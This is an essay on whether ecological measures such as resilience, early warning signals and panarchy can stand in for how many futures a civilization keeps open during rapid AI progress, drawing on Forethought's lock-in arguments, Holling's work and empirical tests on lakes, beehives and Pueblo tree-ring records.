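# Resilience, adaptive capacity and evolvability as measures of how many futures a civilization keeps open

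## What keeping a civilization's options open means, and why ecology is consulted

Optionality is the range of different futures a civilization could still reach by its own later choice. The word comes from finance, where the holder of an option has the right, but no duty, to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. Writers on long-term strategy apply it to whole societies. A country on the eve of a war that could go either way faces very different futures, but it has little optionality if nobody in the country can affect the result.

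Ecologists, biologists and social scientists have older words for related ideas. To ecologists, resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to another way of working. Adaptive capacity is the resources and institutions that let a society plan for change and adjust to it. Evolvability is a population's ability to produce heritable variation that selection can act on. Nobody can count the futures open to a civilization, but researchers have spent decades trying to measure these three properties, which raises the question of whether one of them could serve as a proxy for optionality.

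The question is urgent in 2026 because AI is advancing so fast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions move very slowly. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured in human working time. After METR revised its estimates early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the older figures. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author raised the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. Speed alone would cause only temporary disruption, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman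 (2022) argued in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work people can, would make it feasible to preserve a set of values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions of years. If AI is advancing this fast and their argument is right, some permanent choices may be only years away.

### Viatopia and the case for delay

The philosopher William MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society at a halfway stage, well placed to reach a future close to the best possible even if nobody in it can yet say what that future looks like. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, contrasts this with utopianism, which picks the destination now, and with fixing the most pressing problems one at a time, which gives no way to choose among many huge problems arriving together.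 The essay provisionally lists five conditions that would help a society steer. The first is "preserving optionality." The others are people's ability to reflect on their values, debate in which better arguments win over time, decision procedures that help people realize what they value, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn all this.

The footnoted version of the same essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, has a more precise definition. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. This definition sets a threshold on value and doesn't require a breadth of options, so a society irreversibly headed for a future worth 60% of the best feasible one would qualify with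 no options left. Optionality is therefore a means for MacAskill, useful because nobody yet knows which future to aim for. It is also in tension with the last item on his list, since structures that are hard to overturn are also hard for later people to replace by choice. The essay does not settle how much of one to trade for the other.

None of this comes from ecology. MacAskill illustrates the idea with a teenager who gets a good education before picking a career, and with lost travellers who climb to higher ground to see where they are.

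Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes policies but warns that many of them will probably turn out to be misguided or even harmful. In it, keeping options open mostly means delaying events that would force civilization onto one trajectory. One such event is the rise of an autocracy whose AI systems are loyal to a leader instead of to institutions. Another is a grab for resources in space, which Forethought would postpone by treaty or by norms that take effect only when, for example, the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The paper also proposes slowing the "intelligence explosion", the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

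The most concrete proposal is for new laws and institutions to expire after perhaps 20 years unless a later generation renews them. Thomas Jefferson wanted something similar and put the natural life of a constitution at 19 years. Forethought's example is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started under interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

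Ecology is absent here too, though some of the ideas resemble ecological ones. For example, to guard against coups, Forethought wants the military to buy AI from several providers and wants several branches of government to oversee it. An ecologist might call that redundancy, but the argument for it is purely political.

Delay can also close options. Forethought concedes that one way to slow the intelligence explosion, letting a single country or project get far enough ahead to pause safely, also risks leaving one extremely powerful entity in charge. The economist Robin Hanson objects more broadly to the "long reflection", an earlier proposal by MacAskill and Toby Ord for a safe, stable period in which humanity debates what to aim for. In the passages excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he observes that many small, correlated choices add up within decades to changes that people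 could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Such change is ordinary, and stopping it for centuries would take global coordination far more intrusive than anything needed to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Some options also exist only for those who commit early. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, finm (2026) pointed out that a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract only before the lightning strikes. Preserving options may still be worthwhile, but these objections show that no one could keep every option open, and that a useful measure would have to count the options a protective step closes as well as those it preserves.

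### Johar's distinction between options and continuity

The architect Indy Johar's 2026 essay for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, centres on optionality. He defines it as "maneuver space", the freedom a civilization retains to respond to dangers it can and cannot name, and to failures that spread faster than institutions adapt. His main distinction is between optionality and continuity. A civilization could keep its institutions, technologies, elites and archives, and so continue along what he calls a thin, brittle trajectory, while losing nearly every alternative path of development.

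The distinction is a good one, but Johar's use of it against longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority, is less convincing. He says longtermists tend to care about continuity. Some do, but *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by MacAskill, one of the best-known longtermists, argues at length that survival is only part of what is at stake and that surviving civilizations could differ enormously in value. Johar and longtermists are closer on this point than he allows.

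Johar also wants to measure optionality. Investors would rank projects by "optionality delta", which combines how far a project expands possible futures, how far it stabilizes basics such as soil and water, and how much it lowers the chance of irreversible collapse. They would assess the downside by how fast pathways close, whether the closures are reversible, and whether one closure is likely to set off others. He offers no units for these measures and no way to weigh them against each other. A deeper problem is his reasoning that, because possible futures are beyond counting, losing them carries an effectively infinite downside. Taken literally, this would make the ranking useless, since any two projects that risk closing off unknown futures would be equally and infinitely bad. Johar wrote the essay while Dark Matter Labs, the organisation he co-founded, was setting up an investment vehicle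 to fund this kind of work.

Dark Matter Labs' slide deck *Expanding Civilization Optionality* goes further and splits optionality into the number, quality, resilience, accessibility and reversibility of the pathways open to a society. Its most useful page lists protective measures that reduce future options. For example, hard seawalls reduce local flooding but commit a coast to more seawalls, and surveillance during a crisis reduces visible disorder but can end in coercion. The deck does not yet have a method for turning the five components into a number, but its roadmap schedules one for the first twelve months.

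Johar borrows heavily from ecology, but mostly its vocabulary, without the definitions or methods of measurement that ecologists attach to it. In his account, a civilization with high optionality can absorb disturbance without collapsing and recompose itself afterwards, which is close to a textbook description of resilience. His larger story, in which a planet stored solar energy for ages and used it to become self-aware, comes from the scientist James Lovelock. The introduction to his talk for the same foundation, *Civilizational Optioneering* (Johar, 2026), measures success by a system's ability to evolve and surprise its makers, which is nearer to evolvability.

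### The phrase in Holling's paper

The link between ecology and open options goes back at least to Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), which reviewed how forests, fish stocks and insect populations respond to shocks and drew the modern distinction between resilience and mere steadiness. On the last page of his argument, Holling wrote that a manager who cares about resilience would emphasize "the need to keep options open", along with variety and a regional rather than a local view. Because our knowledge is limited, such a manager assumes that future events will be unexpected and tries to build systems that can cope with them in whatever form they come.

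MacAskill reasons in much the same way, starting from not knowing the best destination, and Johar starts from "deep unknowns". This shared premise is the best reason to consult ecology. People who manage living systems have long had to act without being able to predict what will happen, and Holling proposed ways of measuring resilience earlier in the same paper. His work is a precedent more than a documented source, since Johar's essay does not name him and Forethought's proposals rest on other arguments.

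The fit is also worse than the shared phrase suggests. Holling borrowed from the biologist Lawrence Slobodkin the picture of evolution as a game in which the only payoff is to stay in the game. In that picture, flexibility matters because it helps a population persist. Johar calls persistence continuity and says it is not enough. A writer who uses resilience to measure open futures may therefore be measuring survival instead.

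### Three things the word can cover

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for three abilities. Ecologists use the term "regime" for a persistent way of working that a system tends to return to after small disturbances. A kingdom, for example, might be able to come through a famine with its crown, courts and taxes working as before, and so stay in its present regime. It might be able to move to another known regime by becoming a republic on a model its neighbours already use. Or its people might be able to create a new regime by devising a form of government that nobody has tried.

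A society can have one of these abilities without the others. An efficient secret police could help the kingdom survive the famine while making a republic much harder to reach. A country that keeps redesigning its constitution might not survive the famine at all. Johar moves between all three abilities in a single paragraph without distinguishing them, using high optionality to mean absorbing shocks, recomposing, and keeping several pathways open. MacAskill's humility about the destination makes sense only if the futures kept open include ones that no one has yet thought of.

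Each of the three measures can be provisionally paired with one kind of option. Resilience matches survival in the present regime fairly well, since ecologists define it in much the same way. Adaptive capacity is the closest match for moving to another known regime, but it fits only loosely because a government can spend the same money and expertise on avoiding a change of regime. (Some researchers use a separate term, transformative capacity, for the ability to replace a regime.) Evolvability is the candidate for creating new regimes, but it is unclear what would act as selection, since a society can produce many new ideas and have no way to try them out.

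### What a proxy would have to do

A proxy is something measurable that stands for something nobody can measure directly. Climate scientists use the width of tree rings as a proxy for past temperatures, and they can check it, because for the last century and more they have both the rings and the thermometer readings. Optionality has no thermometer. The futures a society has lost leave no record, which is Johar's point when he describes them as paths never taken. A proposed proxy therefore has to earn trust in other ways, and three tests seem reasonable:

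1. The choice test: does the measure rise and fall with the later choices open to a society?
2. The prediction test: has it predicted outcomes it was not fitted to?
3. The lock-in test: does it stay low when a society is securely locked into one path?

The choice test can reveal losses that other indicators miss. Suppose two countries sign a treaty on space resources that expires after 20 years, and then strike out the expiry clause. Their successors now have fewer futures to choose from, though national income, the number of political parties and the quality of the hospitals have not changed. The test also covers only choices that people can really make. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that the inhabitants of a dystopia are the people least likely to have the ability or the motivation to reflect on whether civilization is worth continuing and to act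 on the answer. This weakens the case for avoiding extinction on the ground that people can always decide later. A measure that counts formally available options would still include that choice, even if people in a dystopia could not really make it.

The prediction test guards against a common fault in index-building, which is to select indicators because the countries that came through the last crisis scored well on them. Such an index will explain that crisis very well, but it needs to be tested on the next crisis or on countries the researcher left out. For whole civilizations, such evidence barely exists, because nobody has watched one go through a transition to advanced AI. The evidence has to come from ecosystems, countries, networks and firms, and it is somewhat weaker when applied to civilizations.

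A measure borrowed from ecology is more likely to fail the lock-in test than any other. Following Finnveden et al., Forethought treats lock-in as a moment after which uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run drops sharply. MacAskill's example is a dominant world power that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution forever. The rulers store copies of the system in several places so that no accident can destroy it, and they reload the original from time to time to check that its successors have not drifted. This gives the regime redundancy and error correction, and advanced technology lets it predict and manage almost any flood or epidemic. MacAskill lists this growing resilience to shocks as a cause of lock-in. The regime would score near the top on a measure based on toughness or backup copies, even though it would have almost no optionality left.

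When the proxy falls also matters. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders secure their power for 10 years, use those years to secure 20 more, and use the 20 to secure another 40. A proxy that fell only in the last of those periods would technically pass the lock-in test, but too late to help anyone prevent the outcome. It would need to fall in the first ten years, when the regime might still look like any other government firmly in power.

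## Resilience: how much disturbance a system absorbs before it changes

In his 1973 paper, Holling argued against judging living systems by how steady they look. An engineer who builds a device for one task, in conditions that vary little, is right to want it to correct every small departure at once. Holling argued that ecologists had inherited this outlook from physics, and that it misled them about forests and fish stocks, which outside events constantly disturb. He distinguished resilience from stability, which he defined as how quickly, and with how little fluctuation, a system returns to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system can be very resilient without being very stable, and vice versa.

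### An unsteady forest and a steady fishery

The spruce budworm, a caterpillar that feeds on conifers in eastern Canada, is very rare in most years. Its numbers exploded six times between the early 1700s and Holling's paper, and each time it destroyed much of the balsam fir in the mature forests. An outbreak needs both mature fir and a run of unusually dry years. By the usual standard this forest is very unstable. Between outbreaks, fir gains on spruce and birch, and without outbreaks it would eventually crowd them out. Outbreaks kill the fir and give the other trees room, and then young fir grows back. All the species survive, and Holling attributed the forest's "enormous resilience" to its instability.

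Later modelling showed that birds keep the budworm rare between outbreaks. In his memoir, *A Journey of Discovery* (2006), Holling recalled that a simulation of the forest did not match the field records until his team added the 35 species of birds that eat the insects. While the trees are small, the birds keep the budworm down. As the forest ages, the same number of birds have to search far more foliage, and at some point they can no longer control the insects. The budworm population therefore has two regimes, scarce and abundant, and the slow growth of the trees brings it closer to shifting from the first to the second.

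Catch records from the Great Lakes showed no obvious sign of trouble before the lake trout collapsed. Lake Michigan yielded around six million pounds of trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The probable trigger was the sea lamprey, a predator that spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built, but lampreys were still very few when the trout collapsed. Holling argued that decades of heavy fishing had left the population unable to withstand even a small extra loss, and that without the lamprey something else would have caused the collapse.

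Some of the stocks also failed to recover. Lake Erie's herring crashed in the early 1920s and stayed scarce after fishing eased. Holling inferred that fishing had pushed them out of one basin of attraction, the set of conditions from which a system returns to the same regime, and into another. The National Academies' *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (1996) warned more generally that fixed rules for constant yields of fish, wood or water produce systems that gradually lose resilience and then break down under disturbances they could once absorb. Holling's memoir describes the same pattern in the 20 to 30 managed forests, fisheries and farming regions that he and his colleagues compared. Managers suppressed a problem, industries grew up that depended on its suppression, and resilience declined without anyone noticing. A long period of calm is therefore poor evidence that a regime,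 including a government, is safe.

Ecologists disputed for decades whether separate basins were real. Holling later called the field evidence on sudden population changes in his 1973 paper "only suggestive", though he thought the evidence on mechanisms was excellent. Savage, in *Resilience Redounding*, found "few true conclusions" in the paper and recommended reading it as a call to arms. In 1985 the ecologists Sousa and Connell searched published population records for signs of multiple stable states and found none. Holling replied that their 45 years of budworm data covered about one cycle, and that a fair test would need several generations of trees, or perhaps a century and a half. He also pointed to later lake experiments that showed flips between states. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test in systems whose slow parts take very long to change. In a civilization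 the slow parts include constitutions, religions and energy systems, and few records cover several complete turnovers of these.

### Two measures and a worked example

To measure resilience, Holling pictured the forces on a system as a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. The system rolls around inside and leaves its regime if it escapes through the gap. His first measure is the area of the bowl, which determines how far a shock can displace the system without pushing it out. The second is how high the lowest point on the rim is above the bottom, which indicates how much the forces themselves would have to change before the system always escaped.

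A simple equation with two regimes shows how these measures behave:

dx/dt = k(x − x³ + h)

Here x is the state of the system, k sets the strength of its internal forces, and h is a steady upward pressure on x. When h is 0, the right-hand side is zero at x = −1, 0 and 1. The system returns to −1 or 1 after a small displacement from either, so these are the two regimes. The forces also balance at 0, but any displacement from there grows, so 0 is the threshold between the regimes. A system at rest in the lower regime can therefore take any upward shock smaller than 1 and still return.

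The table shows the lower regime as the pressure rises, with k set to 1. Width is the distance from the regime to the threshold. Height is the integral of the restoring force over that distance. The return rate is how fast a small displacement dies away.

| h | Lower regime | Threshold | Width | Height | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 1.32 |
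| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a pressure of 0.2 the regime has moved only from −1 to −0.88, and someone watching only x might see nothing wrong, but the width has fallen by a third and the height by two thirds. At about 0.385 the regime and its threshold meet and disappear, and the system moves to the upper regime, by then at about 1.15. Reducing the pressure to 0.3, or even to 0, does not bring the system back, because the upper regime lasts until h falls below about −0.385. Ecologists call this dependence on history hysteresis, and it would explain why Lake Erie's herring stayed scarce after the fishing eased.

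If k triples while h stays at 0, the return rate, 2k, rises from 2 to 6, and the system looks far more stable. The height, k/4, also triples, but the width stays at 1. A sudden shock of 1.1 still pushes the system into the other regime, however quickly it recovered from smaller ones. Holling's two measures give different results here because they apply to different dangers. Width matters for a sudden displacement, and height matters for an outside force that keeps pushing against the internal ones.

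Part of the confusion over the word "resilience" comes from a rival definition. Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, pointed out that the ecologist Stuart Pimm used it for the speed of return to equilibrium, which is what Holling called stability. They traced Pimm's usage to a model with a single equilibrium, of which the simplest case is:

dx/dt = −x

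This system returns to 0 from any displacement, so it has no threshold and, as Ludwig and colleagues put it, "cannot fail us or surprise us". Its basin is infinitely wide and its edge infinitely high, which gives it unlimited resilience by both of Holling's measures, but it has only one possible future. The first equation, at h = 0, has a width of only 1 but can settle in two different states. Ranking the two systems by resilience would therefore place the one with fewer possible futures higher.

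These comparisons are easy because the equations are known exactly. Holling warned that his measures require an immense amount of knowledge, which researchers will seldom have. As a fallback, he proposed sampling a species in many places, fitting a statistical distribution to the counts, and using it to estimate the small probability of local extinction, a count of zero. This could work for aphids, but not for a global civilization, because there is only one to sample.

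The measures also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Ludwig and colleagues note that a forester who wants few budworms will see an outbreak as a loss of resilience, whereas someone considering the whole forest over centuries can see it as part of the forest's renewal. Holling later built a general theory of such cycles, called the adaptive cycle. Political systems raise the same issue. France is on its fifth republic, so its constitutions have not been very resilient, although the French state has been.

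### Signs that a regime is weakening

Hardly anyone has the equation for a real lake or economy, so researchers look for signs that a regime is approaching its end. The best-known sign, shown in the last column of the table, is that the return rate falls towards zero. Theorists call this critical slowing down. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways it shows up in ordinary records. When a system recovers slowly, its state today resembles its state yesterday more closely, so the correlation between successive readings, or autocorrelation, rises. The system also drifts further from equilibrium under the same shocks, so variance rises too.

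Both effects appear in the worked example. With small random shocks and k at 1, the correlation between readings one unit of time apart is about 0.14 when h is 0, 0.27 when h is 0.2 and 0.42 when h is 0.3. The variance is about 1.5 times its original size when h is 0.2 and 2.3 times when h is 0.3. These figures are appealing because anyone with a long enough record could calculate them without knowing what drives the system.

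There are good theoretical reasons for caution, though. A single shock larger than the width of the basin comes without warning, because nothing has slowed down beforehand. Return rates are also a bad way to compare systems. With k at 3 and h at 0.3, the example recovers at a rate of 2.57, faster than with k at 1 and h at 0, though its basin is less than half as wide. In some models, recovery even gets faster as the transition approaches, for example because a slow change squeezes the basin without flattening it. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes cases of this "critical speeding up".

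The published record on early warnings is less encouraging than it looks because of how researchers chose the cases. Dakos and colleagues reviewed about twenty years of applications in ecology, climate and many other fields, and found that most early warnings performed well in the majority of case studies. But O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) report in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* that earlier tests almost exclusively used systems that did undergo a transition. An indicator that rose in every system, healthy or not, would do very well in such tests.

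Early warning indicators perform much worse when researchers include systems that did not change. In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (2016), Burthe, Henrys and colleagues examined 126 long-term records of 55 kinds of marine and freshwater organism and sorted the cases into correct warnings, false alarms and missed turning points. With variance as the indicator, 9% were correct warnings, 53% false alarms and 38% misses. With autocorrelation, the figures were 13%, 47% and 40%. Only about one variance warning in seven was correct, and about four in five turning points came without a variance warning.

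Many of these turning points may not have been the kind that slowing down should precede. O'Brien and colleagues addressed this possibility using plankton records from nine lakes. They treated the plant and animal plankton in each lake as separate communities and first found that only four of the 18 had gone through a true critical transition, with a sudden shift, two distinct states and hysteresis. The best method, which combined information from several species, classified yearly records correctly with a probability of 0.71, but the uncertainty ran from 0.47 to 0.87, so it may have been no better than chance. For the classic single-species method, the probability was 0.29 on the same data. A machine-learning model detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly classified only 20% of the records without one. After the researchers rescaled its training data, it had nearly the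 opposite fault. Lakes are the standard example of ecosystems with alternative regimes, so the methods should have had a good chance of working there.

In the newest test, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) reanalysed temperature readings from ten Italian beehives. Parasitic mites infested five of the colonies, which later collapsed. Treatment kept the other five almost free of mites, providing a comparison group that ecologists rarely have. Variance and autocorrelation often rose before collapse, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives. The researchers scored each indicator by the chance that it would rank a doomed hive above a surviving one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes, and autocorrelation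 scored 0.48 and 0.38. The average temperature did better than either, at 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few for precise estimates, but the researchers also simulated colonies. One year of simulated readings gave no lasting, statistically significant signal, however frequent the readings were. A clear signal needed about 1,600 days of readings, and mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

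That mismatch between the length of the record and the speed of the collapse would be worse for a society going through rapid technological change. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports laboratory experiments on a heated device prone to violent sound-driven oscillations. The indicators gave no false alarms, but they gave less warning when the experimenters changed the driving voltage faster. Good data do not guarantee a warning either. A 2019 study of people with epilepsy found, as its title states, *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*.

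Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, had complained that proposals for early warnings rarely stated their expected error rates, and had shown that these can be severe even under favourable assumptions. The later tests mostly support them. Early warning signals do not yet pass the prediction test on ordinary ecological records, and there is no reason to expect them to do better on national statistics, which are usually shorter and noisier. They might still help someone who already understands a particular system well and has dense data on it. Even with a perfect signal, people would know only that their present regime was about to end, and not how many others they could still reach.

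### Resilient regimes that people want to leave

A regime can be resilient whether or not it is desirable. Ludwig and colleagues describe polluted lakes with few game fish and frequent algal blooms, which sometimes stay that way after people cut the flow of phosphate into the water. Holling wrote in his memoir that the world's economic growth and its dependence on oil, particularly from the Middle East, had locked international politics into a self-destructive state that was extraordinarily hard to transform. A harmful industry can be resilient if the harm is spread thinly and the industry employs enough people in enough districts to survive any single election. Informers, a loyal army and full granaries can make a dictatorship resilient.

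This is why resilience does badly on the choice test. When a ruler bans the opposition, dissolves the courts and jails everyone capable of running a different government, the basin around the present regime widens because there are fewer alternatives for a shock to push the country towards. Meanwhile, its people have fewer choices. In the limit, the country resembles dx/dt = −x, which returns to the same equilibrium after any disturbance. Resilience fails the lock-in test for the same reason. It would rise during the early years of MacAskill's "escape velocity", when a useful measure would need to fall.

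Resilience researchers reply that they have always used the term neutrally. Ludwig and colleagues wrote that the notion "depends upon our objectives", as well as on the time scale and the kind of disturbance. A manager should build up the resilience of a clear lake and try to break down that of a polluted one. Researchers use a separate concept, transformative capacity, for the second task. Holling's memoir mentions work on what makes such transformations succeed.

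This is a convincing defence of the science, but it also supports the point about optionality, since transformative capacity would be unnecessary as a separate concept if resilience already covered the ability to leave. Transformative capacity is also much harder to measure. Width and height have exact definitions, but nothing in the worked equation represents people who could decide to cross the threshold. In that example, transformative capacity would be somebody's ability to supply a push of 0.67 on purpose, or to change h, which depends on who holds power, what they know and whether they can act together.

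Resilience matters for keeping options open because a society destroyed by famine or an epidemic has none left. It is most valuable when it protects the institutions through which people make later choices, such as courts, elections and a free press. But a highly resilient regime resists deliberate change as well as accidents, unless it includes a way for people to change it. Suppose two constitutions can survive the same coups, riots and depressions, but one allows amendment by popular vote and the other forbids amendment. A test based only on those shocks would rate them equally resilient. An assessor would have to examine the amendment rules separately to see that only one constitution leaves the next generation a choice.

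## Panarchy: cycles of growth, collapse and renewal at several scales

Holling's two measures describe how resilient a system is at one moment. By 1986 he thought that resilience also rises and falls over a system's life, in a four-phase sequence called the adaptive cycle. He and the ecologist Lance Gunderson later combined such cycles at many scales into a general theory called panarchy. The theory is relevant to optionality because it appears to identify when a system's future is most open, but researchers have used it far more often than they have tested it.

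### The adaptive cycle

The theory tracks three variables. Potential is the stock of resources a system has built up, such as the nutrients in a forest or the wealth, skills and trust in a society. Connectedness is how tightly the parts of the system control one another. The third variable is resilience, in Holling's sense.

A forest growing back after a fire shows how the three change together. In the growth phase, light and nutrients are plentiful, fast-growing plants spread over open ground, and a storm that flattens some of them makes no lasting difference. Decades later, in the conservation phase, large trees hold most of the nutrients, and the forest uses most of its energy to maintain itself. Walker, Gunderson and colleagues (2006), in *A Handful of Heuristics and Some Propositions for Understanding Resilience*, describe systems at this stage as more interconnected, less flexible and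 more vulnerable to outside disturbance. In the forest, dead wood has piled up as fuel and the trees stand close enough for fire to spread between them, so a spark that would have done little harm 50 years earlier can now destroy the whole stand.

The fire is the release phase and may last only days. In the reorganization phase that follows, nutrients once held in wood are available in the ash and soil, and no established trees occupy the ground. What grows next can depend on which seeds blow in and how much rain they get. The new forest may closely resemble the old one or be quite different.

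| Phase | Potential | Connectedness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Low but rising | Low but rising | High |
| Conservation | High, but tied up in existing structures | High | Falling |
| Release | Drops sharply | Breaks down | Low |
| Reorganization | Recovers, and is free for new uses | Low | Rising |

Theorists call the last two phases the "back loop". *From Complex Regions to Complex Worlds* (Holling, 2004) describes it as both a critical time and a critical opportunity.

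The cycle doesn't fit everything, as Walker and colleagues acknowledge. A bog can slowly fill up and turn into a forest without any release phase. A hurricane can destroy a vigorous young forest that was not brittle. Some societies stay between growth and conservation for long periods by spending resources on buffers and repairs.

### Revolt and remember

A forest contains many patches, each with its own cycle, and belongs to a region whose soils and climate change far more slowly. *Panarchy* (Angeler, Garmestani and Allen, 2018) explains that in a panarchy the large, slow levels and the small, fast ones control each other, whereas hierarchy theory assumes that the large levels control the small ones.

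The upward link is "revolt", in which small, fast failures spread to a larger scale. Walker and colleagues write that this can happen when the small cycles are synchronized, so that they all reach the release phase together, or when they are so tightly linked that one release sets off the next. When all the trees in a landscape are the same age, a fire or pest can cross the entire landscape, but a patchwork of old and young stands tends to stop it.

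In the downward link, called "remember", large, slow structures supply the material for recovery. A forest might regrow from seeds stored in the soil, and a society can rebuild using its surviving organizations and institutions. If a city burns down in a country that is otherwise working well, the national government can provide money, engineers and property records, and the city will probably be rebuilt much as it was. That help also makes a new kind of city less likely. If the country is collapsing too, the citizens have more freedom to build something different but far fewer resources.

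### Two ways of getting stuck

The second of those situations can end in a poverty trap. Walker and colleagues argue that losing too much capital during release can leave a system impoverished and stable, and they suggest parts of the Sahel as examples. There may be few rules to prevent change, but people have no savings, seeds or trust to start anything with.

A rigidity trap closes options in the opposite way. The system has plenty of resources but has committed nearly all of them to the existing order, and its parts are so tightly connected that changing one disturbs the rest. *Fourteen propositions for resilience, fourteen years later* (MathisonSlee, Lade and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of farming and herding in the Sahel that used the idea to explain how a system loses its capacity for novelty and then responds less well to shocks.

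Together the traps suggest that a society's uncommitted resources are a better proxy for optionality than its resilience. Such resources would be scarce in a poverty trap because there are few resources of any kind, and scarce in a rigidity trap because the existing order has absorbed them. This measure might pass the lock-in test, because MacAskill's regime, with its AGI enforcing a constitution forever, would be rich and resilient but would leave nobody else with resources to use differently. However, it is hard to decide which resources count as uncommitted. A large army could be used in many ways, for example, but only those its commander allows.

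The rigidity trap also makes the theory harder to refute. Systems in late conservation are supposed to be brittle, yet a rigidity trap is a late conservation phase that persists. The theory can therefore explain an inflexible empire's collapse as part of the cycle, or its survival for another 500 years as a rigidity trap. To be useful for analyzing lock-in, it would have to predict which outcome to expect.

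### What follows for a civilization

Taken at face value, panarchy implies that a civilization should have the most options just after a collapse, when old controls have gone and resources are free for new uses. It also implies that small experiments should protect the whole, because local failures use up the "fuel" for larger ones, while the surrounding society helps each failed experiment recover.

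The first implication is mistaken because having many open futures is not the same as being able to choose among them. Regrowth after a fire depends heavily on which seeds arrive, and when a government collapses, the army that arrives may determine what follows. Like a country on the eve of a war, a society in that position may face many futures but have little optionality. A civilization that covers the whole planet would also have no larger society to supply the "remember" link.

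A democratic election is a more attractive model, though Walker and colleagues, who call it a "programmed instability", mention it only as an exception to the cycle. An election breaks existing controls and lets in new players without destroying resources, so the society gets some of the openness of the reorganization phase and avoids the losses of release. Forethought's proposal that laws expire after 20 years would work the same way. If panarchy has a practical lesson for keeping options open, it is probably to schedule small reopenings like these, and certainly not to welcome collapse.

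The second implication depends on how separate the experiments are. Ten cities trying ten pension systems can fail one at a time, but if all ten funds hold the same bonds, the failure of one may bring down the others, which would be another case of revolt. Researchers can test this where they can observe many similar units, such as forest patches or banks. They can also test whether systems become more fragile as they age. Testing whether options multiply after a collapse is much harder, because researchers would have to count the directions a society could have taken but didn't.

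### How much of the theory researchers have tested

Published research has mostly used panarchy descriptively. Angeler and colleagues say that no single hypothesis could capture the whole theory, but that researchers can test its premises one by one. They report that researchers have tested many of its predictions empirically, while others exist only in models or can't be tested for lack of data. One testable prediction is that systems are organized at a few distinct scales with gaps between them. They report that cities fall into separate size classes in this way, and that the mix of functions among firms of different sizes is associated with how much employment fluctuates. These results concern how systems are structured and do not show that systems pass through the four phases.

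In 2006, Walker and colleagues set out 14 propositions about resilience, which they warned were too loosely defined to count as formal hypotheses and hoped later work would soon make obsolete. MathisonSlee and colleagues examined 627 publications that had cited the paper by July 2019 and found that nearly half, 302, cited it only in general terms. The propositions most relevant to optionality received little testing. Researchers had tested variations in the adaptive cycle, but the reviewers found no tests of the links between scales, and none of the citing papers discussed the possibility that a system can reorganize in several different ways. One study found that resilience had not always declined before a collapse, contrary to what the cycle implies.

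A review of 112 studies, *The adaptive cycles of woodlands, croplands, rangelands, and fisheries* (2024), is more damaging because it covers the resource systems for which the theory should work best. It describes the theory's application as largely haphazard, because no agreed procedure stops researchers from manipulating their data to fit the cycle. Almost any long history contains a rise, a settled period, a crisis and a recovery, and a researcher who picks the dates afterwards can label them as the four phases. The review proposes a seven-step procedure to prevent this. Until researchers widely apply something like it, case studies that report an adaptive cycle deserve little weight.

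### The Pueblo record

Unlike people who study living societies, archaeologists can follow several societies from beginning to end. The best record for this purpose comes from the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest, who built with timber whose rings show the year each tree was felled. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used yearly counts of felled trees between about 500 and 1300 as a proxy for building activity. Building repeatedly boomed and slumped, and the slumps coincided with the break-up of communities and with new styles of architecture and pottery.

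The researchers looked for critical slowing down, the early warning signal described in the previous section, before five of these transformations. They removed the long-term trend from each series and calculated the autocorrelation and variance of the remainder in a moving window, usually of 60 years. Both measures rose before four of the five transformations. To see whether chance could explain the rise in autocorrelation, they generated 1,000 randomized versions of each series with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations. The combined probability of such a result by chance was 0.0038.

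Drought alone does not explain the pattern. The team again used tree rings to estimate how much of the area was suitable for growing maize each year, and found several severe dips with no transformation afterward. They suggest that inequality, violence and depleted land gradually weakened people's attachment to the existing order, until a fairly minor shock was enough to end it.

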